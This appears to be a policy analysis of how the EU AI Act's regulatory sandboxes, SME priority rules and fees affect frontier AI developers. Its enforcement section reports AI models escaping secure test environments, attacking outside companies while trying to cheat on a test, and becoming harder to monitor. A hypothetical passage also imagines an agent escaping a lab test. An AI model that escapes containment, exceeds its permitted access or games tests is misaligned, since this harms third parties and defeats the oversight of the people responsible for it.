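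Google's technology entered the sandbox as part of the Airbus assistant, which runs on Google's cloud and uses its Gemini model to answer workers' questions about a document of standard operating instructions. Airbus was the participant and Google a supplier. Applicants had to own the intellectual property in their system, and Airbus doesn't own Gemini, so the ministry must have applied that rule to the application built around the model. Officials could learn how often the assistant misreads an instruction and whether workers can catch the mistake. Every stage of the programme dealt with the applicant's system, and none required Google to explain how it had trained or tested Gemini.

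The absence of frontier AI developers may not mean much, because the sandbox had no category for general-purpose models. Eligibility seems to have changed during the planning. When pre-registration opened, the law firm Linklaters described the sandbox as open to high-risk systems "including in the areas of biometric identification and general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT". Sifted also reported that it was aimed partly at companies working on foundation models (large general-purpose models). By January 2025, the list of eligible systems covered only high-risk uses and products.

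The ministry enforced this limit, rejecting nine applications because their documents didn't show that the system was high-risk. This was one of the most common reasons for rejection. The nine included CapibaraGPT, from the Galician cooperative Anachroni, and GPTadvisor, which both sound like products based on language models. OpenAI would probably have had the same trouble with ChatGPT, unless it had applied with a version for hiring or medical use.

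Google, Microsoft and Meta all have offices in Spain, so location was no obstacle. They could have entered with a high-risk product if they had one and wanted advice on it. The Spanish list shows at most that none of the seven thought this worth doing in the first call. It is weak evidence about whether they would enter a sandbox designed for their models, because Spain didn't offer one. The next calls could be a better test if they cover more kinds of system. But Spain's AI bill, which the government approved in May 2026, ties additional sandboxes to the authorities that supervise particular sectors, so they will probably admit more systems for hospitals, banks and machinery.

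### Sandboxes for data protection and health

The Spanish result doesn't show whether any of the seven has taken part in the data-protection sandboxes of Norway, the UK and France, in earlier rounds of the UK's sandbox for medical AI, or in Utah's programme. These schemes work under different laws, so the mix of participants could be quite different.

In theory, data-protection sandboxes are a better fit for a frontier developer. Data protection law applies whenever a company trains a model on personal data, however the model is later used, so the company could have a useful question to bring to a sandbox without having a high-risk product. The Datasphere Initiative includes some of these sandboxes in its list of AI sandboxes because data protection authorities have begun to use them for new applications of AI.

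France Travail's entry in the French sandbox, however, looks much like Airbus's in Spain. Both entrants are large organisations rather than start-ups, and both brought in a tool built on a language model. Large organisations that use language models have their own legal questions, and a sandbox is a reasonable place to ask them, but the answers mostly concern what the model's user should do.

Utah's exemptions from state rules should attract companies of any size whose product would otherwise break any of those rules. A developer that offers the same assistant nationwide would gain little from an exemption in one state.

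The newest scheme covers the products closest to what frontier developers sell. On 23 November 2026 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened a mental-health round of its AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. It runs the round with NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, and the charitable foundation Wellcome is funding the work. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) invites applications and names no participants yet. The regulators want to determine what evidence such products should need and which safeguards are proportionate.

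The MHRA cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Many of them were presumably using a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Some of these chatbots may have a medical purpose and fall under the rules for medical devices. A start-up that sells a therapy app has to know whether those rules apply before it can sell to the health service. The developer of a general assistant can say that its product has no medical purpose and change nothing, even if far more people use it for support. Applying to the Airlock might undermine that claim. If only therapy start-ups take part, the Airlock will leave out the chatbots that most people use.

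| Programme | Entrants | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox, 2025–26 | 12: nine mostly small technology companies, two large companies, one research foundation | How to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements |
| France's data-protection sandbox | Include France Travail, a public body | How to limit personal data in a tool that runs on a language model |
| UK AI Airlock, mental-health round | None named yet; applications opened in November 2026 | How regulators should evaluate AI products for mental health |

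## How the EU AI Act gives small firms priority

Spain wrote its own selection rules and gave extra points to applications that involved small firms. The AI Act puts small firms ahead of others in every national AI sandbox in the EU. The current access rules come from the 2024 Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved governments' deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

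The same amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An authority has up to three months to answer an application. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a start-up that applies that day with a hiring tool might not hear back until early November, a month before the requirements begin. Priority could therefore help the start-up a lot, and an earlier opening could help it even more.

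### Open to every provider, with small firms first

Article 57(1) requires each member state to have a national sandbox. A state can do this alone or jointly with other countries, and can add regional sandboxes or ones for particular sectors.

Article 58 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act opens sandboxes to any AI system provider that meets the criteria. It calls for "broad and equal access" and for sandboxes to keep up with demand. Entry is free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs. A provider can apply with a deployer (an organisation that will use the system) or another partner. Participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a firm shouldn't need to repeat it in each country where it sells.

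Article 62 gives SMEs, including start-ups, priority access to sandboxes if they meet the eligibility and selection criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. A Californian start-up with no European branch can still apply, but it doesn't get priority.

Equal access and priority are compatible if every provider has the same right to apply and faces the same criteria, and size matters only in deciding who goes first among those that pass. The Commission probably intended this, since its draft rules called for selection that is "fair and equal while allowing priority access" for SMEs.

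### Which firms count as small

The Act takes its definition of an SME from a 2003 Commission recommendation. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The next class up is the small mid-cap enterprise, or SMC. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, an SMC has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

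A firm has to meet only one of the two financial limits. An AI laboratory with 100 employees, €2 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale would pass the SME test on turnover, unless its ties to a larger company took it over the limits. Its computing power and the capability of its models don't affect the result. Such laboratories are rare, though, and established frontier developers have far too many employees to qualify as SMEs or SMCs.

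The 2026 amendments added SMCs to the Act because a growing company could lose all its help at once when it outgrew SME status. The preamble describes SMCs as faster-growing and more innovative than SMEs, but with similar administrative difficulties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act's opening article now names both groups as the focus of its support for innovation.

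In practice, SMCs get some of the benefits:

| Benefit | SMEs | SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in an AI Office sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Free entry to sandboxes | Yes, apart from exceptional costs | No |
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management | Yes, if the firm has no partner or linked companies | No |
| Lower ceiling on fines | Yes | Yes |

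SMCs get priority only in the sandbox that the AI Office may set up, though Steptoe lists "privileged access to sandboxes" among their benefits. The amendments did not change Article 62, which gives SMEs priority, or the part of Article 58 that gives them free entry. A firm that outgrows the SME limits therefore keeps its simpler paperwork but loses free entry and priority in national sandboxes.

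### How authorities choose, and what they can charge

The Commission adopted its detailed rules for the sandboxes, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, in November 2026. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, reproduces the preamble in English on its page *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026).

None of the selection criteria in the preamble depends on the applicant's size. An authority looks at the regulatory or practical challenge in the project, such as a legal requirement that is unclear or hard to meet, or the lack of a suitable place to test. The British financial regulator, by contrast, counts an applicant's own compliance department against it. The EU's rules tie the need for help to the project, so a large company with many lawyers can still show that it has a hard legal question.

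A large company might do well on some of the other criteria. Authorities consider how much a project would teach them about a sector, whether those lessons would help other developers, and how the project would benefit the public. A product that millions of people will use could score highly on these criteria. However, authorities can also consider their own capacity, which may count against a very large or complicated project.

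Authorities can add their own criteria if these are reasonable, proportionate and justified. An authority that awarded points for the types of organisation in an application, as Spain did, would have to justify doing so. Authorities may also focus on particular sectors for a time. For the developer of a general-purpose assistant, a round reserved for health or transport could be a bigger obstacle than the priority rule.

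An earlier version of the rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), included "economic viability" among the criteria. This could have hurt young start-ups, many of which have no profits and little revenue. The preamble to the final rules still discusses a proposal's maturity but no longer mentions viability.

SMEs and public bodies enter sandboxes free, though an authority can recover exceptional costs if it warns them in advance. It may charge everyone else the full cost of the services it provides, but must announce the fees before participation starts. Charging is optional, so a country that wants to attract large companies could let them in free too.

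Nobody has published typical fees yet. If an AI sandbox cost $1 million to run, as a financial one may, and had 12 participants like Spain's, covering the full cost would take a fee of about $80,000 each. AI sandboxes may cost more, but even a fee several times higher is unlikely to keep out frontier developers, which spend billions on computing power.

### What happens when places run out

The Act doesn't explain how priority works, and different methods would produce very different groups of participants. Suppose a sandbox has ten places, and eight SMEs and five large companies meet the criteria. If the authority admits every qualifying SME first, the large companies compete for the last two places. If it admits the ten best projects and uses priority only to break ties, all five large companies could get in.

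The wording favours the first method, because it gives priority to any SME that meets the criteria, not only to one that ties with a larger rival. Under that method, a round with ten or more qualifying SMEs would have no room for a large company, even one that was entitled to apply and had an excellent project.

None of this matters if there are enough places, and some countries may struggle to fill their sandboxes at all, as happened in finance.

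Since participation in one country's sandbox counts throughout the EU, a large company with offices in Dublin, Paris and Madrid could also apply wherever the queue is shortest. Marcelin worries that some national authorities will have more resources than others and that providers may deliberately choose the less strict sandboxes. The Commission's common criteria should make this harder, but they can't ensure that every authority has the same number of experienced staff. Choosing between countries is also easier for a company with several European offices than for a start-up with one, so it could offset some of the advantage that priority gives to small firms.

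### The AI Office's own sandbox

Article 57(3a), added in 2026, lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox, which would give priority to SMEs and SMCs. But it would accept only systems covered by Article 75(1), which the AI Office supervises in place of national authorities.

Most of these are AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the assistant and the underlying model. Since July 2026, the provision has also covered systems and models from different companies in the same corporate group, so a developer can't move its assistant to national supervision by putting it and the model in separate subsidiaries.

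Article 75(1) also covers AI systems that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission gives this designation to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

National authorities still supervise some products even when one company makes both the system and the model. These include medical devices and other products covered by EU safety legislation, systems for critical infrastructure, systems used in the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions.

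Very few small firms fit this scope. Most start-ups whose products use a language model rely on somebody else's, because training a competitive one is expensive. Others train their own models for a single purpose, such as recognising faces, so the models aren't general-purpose. The exceptions, such as small companies that train language models for particular languages or professions, are a small part of the market.

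The AI Office's sandbox would probably have excluded all 12 participants in Spain's sandbox. Six had systems for critical infrastructure, medical products or machinery, which Article 75(1) leaves to national authorities even if the provider makes its own model. Airbus, one of these six, would also have been ineligible because its assistant runs on Google's Gemini. The other six worked on tasks such as age checks, credit scoring and matching freelancers with projects, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that any of them had trained a general-purpose model. However, Spain admitted only high-risk systems, so its list may understate how many small firms have such a model.

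Small firms may have a better chance if they supply very large platforms. Article 75(1) applies to companies that provide systems "integrated into" such a platform. On that wording, a 20-person company whose moderation software runs inside a large social network would be in scope, even if it had built the software on another company's model. But it would probably need the platform as a customer first, and until it had that contract it would have to use its national sandbox.

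Frontier developers and owners of large platforms best fit the scope of the AI Office's sandbox. They have the lowest priority for entry, but there may be very few applicants with higher priority.

A bigger obstacle is that the sandbox may not open for years, if at all. The Commission originally proposed that the AI Office set it up from 2028, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The final law allows but doesn't require the AI Office to create a sandbox, and sets no date.

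Until then, a frontier developer with an ordinary chat assistant may have nowhere to apply. The EU's amending regulation is meant to avoid overlap between the two levels, and it describes national sandboxes as being for systems under national supervision, which mostly doesn't cover ChatGPT. But nothing in the law expressly requires a national authority to refuse such a product, and Article 58 is open to any provider, so an authority might accept one anyway. It would then be advising on a product for which another body enforces the Act.

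If no frontier developer brings its main assistant to a national sandbox in 2027 or 2028, lack of interest and the division of supervision will both be possible explanations.

### Three firms under the same rules

The start-up described earlier, which sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants, has 30 employees and an office in the EU, and uses a language model from a large AI company. As an SME, it enters its national sandbox free and with priority. It could apply together with an employer that plans to use the tool. It will need technical information about the model, and the Act requires a written agreement with the supplier on the information, access and assistance it will get. The start-up also has priority in the AI Office's sandbox, but that sandbox is no use to it because another company makes the model.

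A second company has 600 employees and a turnover of €120 million. It trains its own general-purpose model and sells an assistant that drafts contracts. As an SMC, it would have priority in the AI Office's sandbox but might have to pay. If it adapted the assistant into a medical device, that product would belong in a national sandbox, where the company would have no more priority than the largest firms. If its turnover and balance sheet both exceeded the SMC limits, it would also lose its priority in the AI Office's sandbox, even if it still had 600 employees.

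The third company is a frontier developer with thousands of employees. Its general assistant would be eligible for the AI Office's sandbox, but any qualifying SME or SMC would have priority. It could enter a national sandbox with a medical product or a system that helps run an electricity grid, but qualifying SMEs would have priority there. In either case, it might have to pay the full cost.

Timing also matters for the frontier developer, because sandboxes are for systems that haven't reached the market. The Commission's 2025 draft made an exception for existing products about to undergo substantial modification. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant every few months might be able to use such an exception, but it would have to delay a release or test the new version while the old one stayed on sale. The recruitment start-up doesn't face this problem with its first product,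 which isn't on the market yet.

The EU AI Act gives smaller firms priority access to sandboxes, but it doesn't exclude frontier developers because of their size. They may have to pay a fee, which they can easily afford. The priority rule is a poor explanation for a frontier developer staying out of a sandbox that covers its product and has room for it.

### Can small firms use their priority?

Priority gets a firm into a sandbox sooner, but it doesn't reduce the work that follows. Shakers, which took part in Spain's sandbox, could have used an extra employee for the paperwork. In a 30-person firm, that would be more than 3% of the staff. Even with priority, a start-up may therefore be unable to afford to take part.

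The smallest firms are likely to have the most trouble finding staff time to apply. The Act gives a company with five employees the same priority as one with 240, though the larger one may well have a compliance officer. If staff time decides who applies, most of the benefit will go to medium-sized firms.

Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires sandbox procedures to be simple enough for firms with limited legal and administrative capacity. Where relevant, authorities must also direct participants, particularly SMEs and start-ups, to services such as guidance on the Act, help with standards and certification, places to test, and the European Digital Innovation Hubs, which are publicly funded centres that help firms adopt new technology. The Commission's rules add common templates, which authorities may adjust only when strictly necessary.

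A better reply to the critics is that the recruitment start-up has to meet the high-risk requirements whether or not it enters a sandbox, so much of the work isn't extra. If the authority helps with those requirements, participation could save time. The only extra work is the application, the meetings and the reporting.

This is convincing for a firm already preparing for the high-risk requirements, but less so for one still deciding what its product should do, because that firm would be using scarce staff time on documents it may have to rewrite. The help also doesn't pay wages. Small firms did apply to Spain's unpaid sandbox, so the burden doesn't stop all of them, but the Spanish list doesn't show how many others looked at the form and gave up.

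A well-staffed national authority can answer a start-up's questions in a few days, but an overstretched one may take weeks. In its December 2026 recommendation on sandboxes, the Council asks governments to keep the administrative burden low for both authorities and innovators, according to The Brussels Times. The Commission had proposed the recommendation in September alongside a planned European Innovation Act, and Divissenko sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. It isn't binding, so how quickly small firms get answers will still depend on how many staff their government hires.

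## What a frontier developer would gain and give up

Fees and the priority rule would rarely keep a frontier developer out of a sandbox that had room for its product, so its main decision is whether to apply. Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, has examined that decision for providers of high-risk AI systems. Most of the reasons she gives against joining also apply to start-ups, but the benefits and drawbacks balance differently for a company that already has lawyers, investors and regular contact with the Commission.

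### Guidance and investors

Guidance is the main benefit of an AI Act sandbox. A frontier developer's lawyers may know the Act as well as most officials do, but they can only guess how an authority will apply a new law. Ahern notes that a provider may worry about missing a risk that a regulator later decides was foreseeable. A company that talks to regulators before they have settled on a view may also gain market share.

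A national authority can only advise on what it supervises, though. If a frontier developer builds a medical product, the authority can explain what documentation the product needs. It can't say how the developer should assess the risk that its model will break into other companies' networks, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. A frontier developer's most expensive legal questions are probably about the model.

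Joining a sandbox seems to help young firms raise money, but it would hardly help a frontier developer do so, because its investors already know the company.

### Faster approval

Under Article 57(7), a participant gets an exit report but no presumption of conformity. Ahern explains that a company does get that presumption if it applies harmonised standards (technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request). The ordinary route therefore gives a company a stronger legal result than the sandbox does. Ahern also cites research on other EU product rules, which found that the presumption makes every other way of showing compliance slower and more expensive.

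The standards are late, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites their delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. Until the standards are ready, developers have fewer alternatives to a sandbox, so its guidance should be worth more in 2027 than a few years later.

An exit report can speed up conformity assessment, which helps a company whose product an outside body has to check, such as the maker of certain medical devices. But for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system, so there is no outside assessment to speed up. A frontier developer's main products wouldn't benefit either, because general-purpose models and ordinary chat assistants, which aren't high-risk, need no conformity assessment.

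Some people want to make the exit report count for more. Ahern cites a proposal to tie simpler and faster assessments to sandbox documents. Luxembourg plans to offer participants an "assurance of compliance" and leave formal certification to the assessment bodies. Critics of such ideas worry about risk-washing, in which a product looks safe because a regulator was involved with it. The proposals could make sandboxes more attractive to a large medical-device company, but they would do little for the developer of a general assistant.

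### Relief from fines

Under Article 57(12), as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, "no administrative fines shall be imposed by the authorities" for breaches of the Act if a company keeps to its sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

The protection can also extend to other laws. For example, if a data protection authority was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance, it can't fine the participant under data protection law. This may be worth more to a large company than the relief under the AI Act, because data protection fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The July amendments require data protection authorities to be involved whenever a system in a sandbox processes personal data, so participants should often qualify for this relief.

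All this covers only fines. An authority can still find that the participant broke the law, as Ahern points out, and anyone harmed during the test can sue for damages. The risk from such lawsuits grows with the number of people in the test. A start-up that tries its software on 200 job applicants risks much less than a company that tries an assistant on 200,000 customers, and claimants have more reason to sue a company that can pay. Ahern suggests requiring participants to take out insurance, which is how the UK dealt with liability for self-driving cars. She thinks liability became a more pressing question in 2025, when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive.

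The sentence on damages covers "providers and prospective providers", but the condition for relief from fines mentions only prospective providers. This is probably a drafting slip, and Ahern reads the relief as covering participants in general. Still, a company whose assistant is already on sale would want the authority to confirm in writing that the relief applies to it.

### Does the relief cover a developer's models?

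A frontier developer has one set of obligations for its products and another for the models inside them. According to Osborne Clarke, Article 2 of the Act lists companies that sell AI systems separately from those that put general-purpose models on the market. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect those models against theft and report serious incidents.

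In a national sandbox, the protection in Article 57(12) almost certainly covers only the AI system, not these obligations. The article doesn't address the question directly, and its reference to infringements of "this Regulation" could be read literally to include the rules on models. But a sandbox plan covers an AI system, and the protection depends on following an authority's guidance. National authorities have no power over models, which the amending regulation describes as the Commission's exclusive competence. It would be strange if a Spanish or German official's advice about a hiring tool stopped the Commission from fining a company over the security of its model.

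The case is closer for the sandbox that the AI Office may set up, because the same office would give the guidance and enforce the rules on models. Article 57(3a) also replaces references to national authorities with references to the AI Office "where relevant". A developer could argue that guidance on its assistant inevitably touched on the model. But this sandbox, too, is only for systems, so a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on that argument.

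Suppose a developer takes a hiring assistant into a national sandbox and follows every instruction. Then an agent that runs on the same model escapes from a test in the developer's own laboratory and attacks another company. The sandbox would protect the developer from fines over the hiring assistant, but not from a fine over the escape, which is the larger legal risk.

### Disclosure

Ahern thinks companies may hesitate to show algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors. Article 78 obliges those officials to keep the information confidential, and Spain promised its participants permanent confidentiality. Under the Commission's draft sandbox rules, available from Astrid, authorities would have to respect this duty while sharing what they learn. These aims conflict somewhat, because a useful public lesson from a sandbox with 12 participants can easily identify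 one of them.

When Airbus brought an assistant based on Google's Gemini into Spain's sandbox, the officials dealt with Airbus. A frontier developer that entered with its own assistant would deal with officials directly. They could reasonably ask how it chose the training data or tested the model, if either affected the product's safety.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents about a frontier developer's models, so showing it some of the same material in a sandbox would give away less than it would have before. Each national authority that saw the material, however, would be one more organisation holding the company's secrets.

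### Suspension and corrective action

If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the participant has to reduce it. Under Article 57(11), the authority can suspend the test in the meantime, or stop it permanently if the risk can't be reduced effectively, and must then inform the AI Office. Ahern suspects that some companies will stay away from sandboxes because they fear what regulators would find "under the hood".

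A suspended test is bad for any company, but a frontier developer has more at stake because the AI Office, which receives notice of suspensions, also supervises its models and can open an investigation. A start-up usually has no other dealings with the office. Under the Act, the Commission can read an exit report only if the company agrees, but the notice of a suspension does not require the company's agreement. A problem that a national authority found in a single product could therefore prompt questions about the model behind it.

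The authorities also keep their ordinary powers in the sandbox. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, they are supposed to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI", but Ahern warns that this guarantees nothing.

A company should want to find dangerous flaws before launch, when they are cheapest to fix. A frontier developer can do this with its own staff or outside testers, and then decide what to do before a regulator gets involved. A small firm often can't afford such testing, so it has more to gain from the regulator's tests and less choice about who sees the results.

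### Delay

Spain's sandbox took about a year and a half from the call for applications to the closing event.

Frontier developers often replace their models within months. In a programme as long as Spain's, the model the authority first examined might be out of use before the exit report was finished. The developer could keep the old model in its product until the programme ended, but then it would be selling something worse than its competitors offer. Or it could update the product and ask the authority to examine it again.

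There is little direct evidence that large companies see things this way. Ahern cites what she calls anecdotal evidence from people who advise on the AI Act, who suggest that larger companies with good lawyers and strong testing may feel confident enough to go straight to conformity assessment, because a sandbox could prolong and duplicate the work. She doesn't say how many advisers said this or which companies they had in mind. Their account is plausible, but they sell an alternative to the sandbox, and they were describing large companies in general rather than frontier developers.

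### An example with invented figures

Suppose a start-up and a frontier developer have each built a hiring tool, and a sandbox is open to both. In reality, the AI Office would supervise the frontier developer's tool if it ran on the company's own model, and the AI Office has no sandbox yet. The figures in the table are invented and given in thousands of euros. The risk figures are rough estimates of possible losses, weighted by how likely they are.

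| Item | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guidance | +120 | +300 |
| Signal to investors | +60 | 0 |
| Relief from fines | +10 | +200 |
| Faster approval | 0 | 0 |
| Staff time | −70 | −150 |
| Fee | 0 | −80 |
| Disclosure of secrets | −10 | −100 |
| Risk of a suspended test | −20 | −100 |
| **Result without delay** | **+90** | **+70** |
| One month's delay to launch | −10 | −2,000 |
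| **Result with delay** | **+80** | **−1,930** |

Whether the sandbox is worthwhile also depends on how long it delays the tool's launch. The start-up expects to earn €10,000 a month from its tool at first, so it would break even at a delay of nine months. The frontier developer expects to earn €2 million a month because it already has customers who would buy the tool on the first day, so it would break even at a delay of about one day.

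The fee makes little difference. Even if the authority waived it, a month's delay would cost the frontier developer €1.85 million.

The developer might avoid the delay by testing a new version while still selling the old one. It would then gain €70,000, which is very little for a company of that size. If its managers estimated the cost of disclosing secrets at €200,000 instead of €100,000, the gain would become a loss.

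A hard legal question could reverse the result. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its tool will lead to a €50 million fine after launch, and that the authority's guidance would remove that risk. The guidance is then worth another €2.5 million, and the developer comes out €570,000 ahead despite the month's delay. So a frontier developer can have a reason to enter, but only if its product has a serious legal problem that the authority running the sandbox can resolve.

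### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, suits a frontier developer's models better than a sandbox does. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last for the most capable models. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets the Act's obligations for models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

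The code helps with what the sandbox leaves out. It concerns the model, it applies for as long as the model is on the market, and a company can use it without holding back a product. But signing it doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid enforcement. Under the July amendments, the Commission must assess whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, monitor how well it works and publish its view of whether it is adequate.

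A common criticism of the code is that compliance rests largely on a company's own statements. In November, several non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is a fair criticism of the code as a tool of oversight, but the reliance on self-reporting also makes the code more attractive to a developer than months of supervision by a regulator.

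### Direct contact and private testing

Large developers also deal with the EU institutions directly. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Some governments test models before release, which gives developers another channel. A start-up with a hiring tool is unlikely to get that sort of attention, so the sandbox may be its best chance of a long conversation with a regulator.

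Article 60 allows a company to test high-risk products in real conditions outside a sandbox, alone or with future customers. Until July 2026, this covered only the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The amendments added AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

Ahern describes this as independent, unsupervised testing that well-resourced companies may prefer. "Unsupervised" overstates the freedom a little, because the market surveillance authority must approve the company's testing plan and participants generally have to give informed consent. The authority's silence for 30 days can count as approval, however, and the company doesn't have to compete for a place or work with a case officer. A company with the staff to design a sound test gets to start earlier, but without the regulator's advice.

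Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems, so a developer can't use it to test a general-purpose model as such. For an ordinary assistant, a developer can run internal tests, pay outside experts to attack the system, or release a trial version to a small group of users. Ahern also mentions private companies that sell sandboxes as a service. Their customers get a similar place to test without direct exposure to regulators, but they don't get an official's interpretation of the law.

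### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office's dealings with frontier developers were mostly voluntary. Shortly before that date, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office would gain the power to demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to models. Companies that break the rules on models now also risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the same report. A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The costs and savings of a sandbox for one product are minor compared with a fine of that size.

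The 36 people in the headline work in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe reported, based on an answer from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The two counts probably overlap. Either way, a few dozen people oversee developers that each employ thousands. If the AI Office opened its own sandbox, it would probably need some of the same experts.

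The first test came from incidents during the developers' own safety work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Stan's account, the models were trying to cheat on the test and reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had guessed login details and entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These test environments are technical barriers around a model and are unrelated to regulatory sandboxes, although news stories often call them "sandboxes".

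OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which draws on Euronews. Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Act's panel of independent scientists also held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

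In November, according to Uuk, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

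It is unclear how far the Act reaches in these cases. It exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish something that happened during a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer testing in its own laboratory has less to fear from the Act, so a sandbox's relief from fines would be worth less. That relief would still matter for tests in real conditions, which the exemption doesn't cover.

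Joining a national sandbox would probably do little to show the AI Office that a company in OpenAI's position was willing to cooperate. The Office had already received voluntary documents from both companies and wanted more, and its questions about security and monitoring would remain unanswered. With an investigation possible, lawyers would probably also advise against giving any authority more material than it had asked for.

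### Large companies value legal certainty too

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) argues that sandboxes can benefit companies of every size. CIPL is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton, funded in part by more than 85 member companies. Its *Learning from Practice* (2025) argues that companies need legal certainty to bring new technology to market and that a well-run sandbox can provide it.

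CIPL cites feedback from participants in the data-protection sandbox run by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a UK regulator. They estimated that they had saved up to £500,000 on costs such as lawyers and consultants. That figure is the top of the range, and companies tend to overestimate the value of something they chose to do. Even if it is accurate, a saving of that size would transform the finances of many start-ups but make no visible difference to a frontier developer. A large company wants regulatory certainty, because an unexpected ban or product recall could cost it far more than legal fees.

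CIPL acknowledges that companies hesitate to enter. It lists the fear of losing a head start over competitors, exposure to enforcement, leaks of confidential information and bad publicity, which is close to Ahern's list. Its recommendations to regulators respond to most of these concerns:

- **Forbearance.** Regulators should use their discretion in favour of participants who act in good faith. The ICO, for instance, issues comfort letters saying that such participants won't face immediate penalties.
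- **Confidentiality.** Formal agreements should mark which material is sensitive.
- **Lasting answers.** A regulator should stand by its conclusions unless the product changes materially or causes unforeseen harm.
- **Recognition across borders.** A company shouldn't have to repeat its sandbox work in each EU country.
- **Coordination.** A company whose product falls under several laws should get consistent advice from all the regulators concerned.

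The AI Act already goes some way towards forbearance, confidentiality and recognition across borders.

A frontier developer would struggle most to get lasting answers from a sandbox. If it replaces the model in its assistant, the new version may behave differently in the respects the authority examined, so the authority could hardly promise that its conclusions still held. A bank that uses a stable credit-scoring system might rely on the authority's conclusions for years.

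CIPL's advice on when to use a sandbox also suggests that a frontier developer's main products are a poor fit. CIPL sees limited benefit in bringing in a product that is already widely available, as the leading chat assistants are in their current form. For a narrow question, it recommends something quicker, such as the ICO's advice service, which answers within 15 working days. A frontier developer with one question about personal data might well prefer that service to a year in a sandbox.

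The paper doesn't show that frontier developers want to enter. CIPL thanks regulators, the AI Office and a few organisations such as Allied for Startups for their comments, but no frontier developers, and it says that its views are not those of any individual member. Its argument is most convincing for a large company with a new, high-risk product, such as a hospital system that processes patient data, and a legal question that several regulators might answer differently. CIPL suggests that some national authorities could specialise in fields such as health, finance or general-purpose AI. An authority with expertise in general-purpose AI would give a frontier developer better advice, although under the present rules it couldn't decide whether the developer's models complied.

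## When large companies do take part

Large companies play a bigger part in AI sandboxes than participant lists show. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), a company can have its own product tested as a participant, supply technology to the participants, or host a sandbox. Participants are often start-ups and other small firms, while suppliers tend to be large technology companies or specialists.

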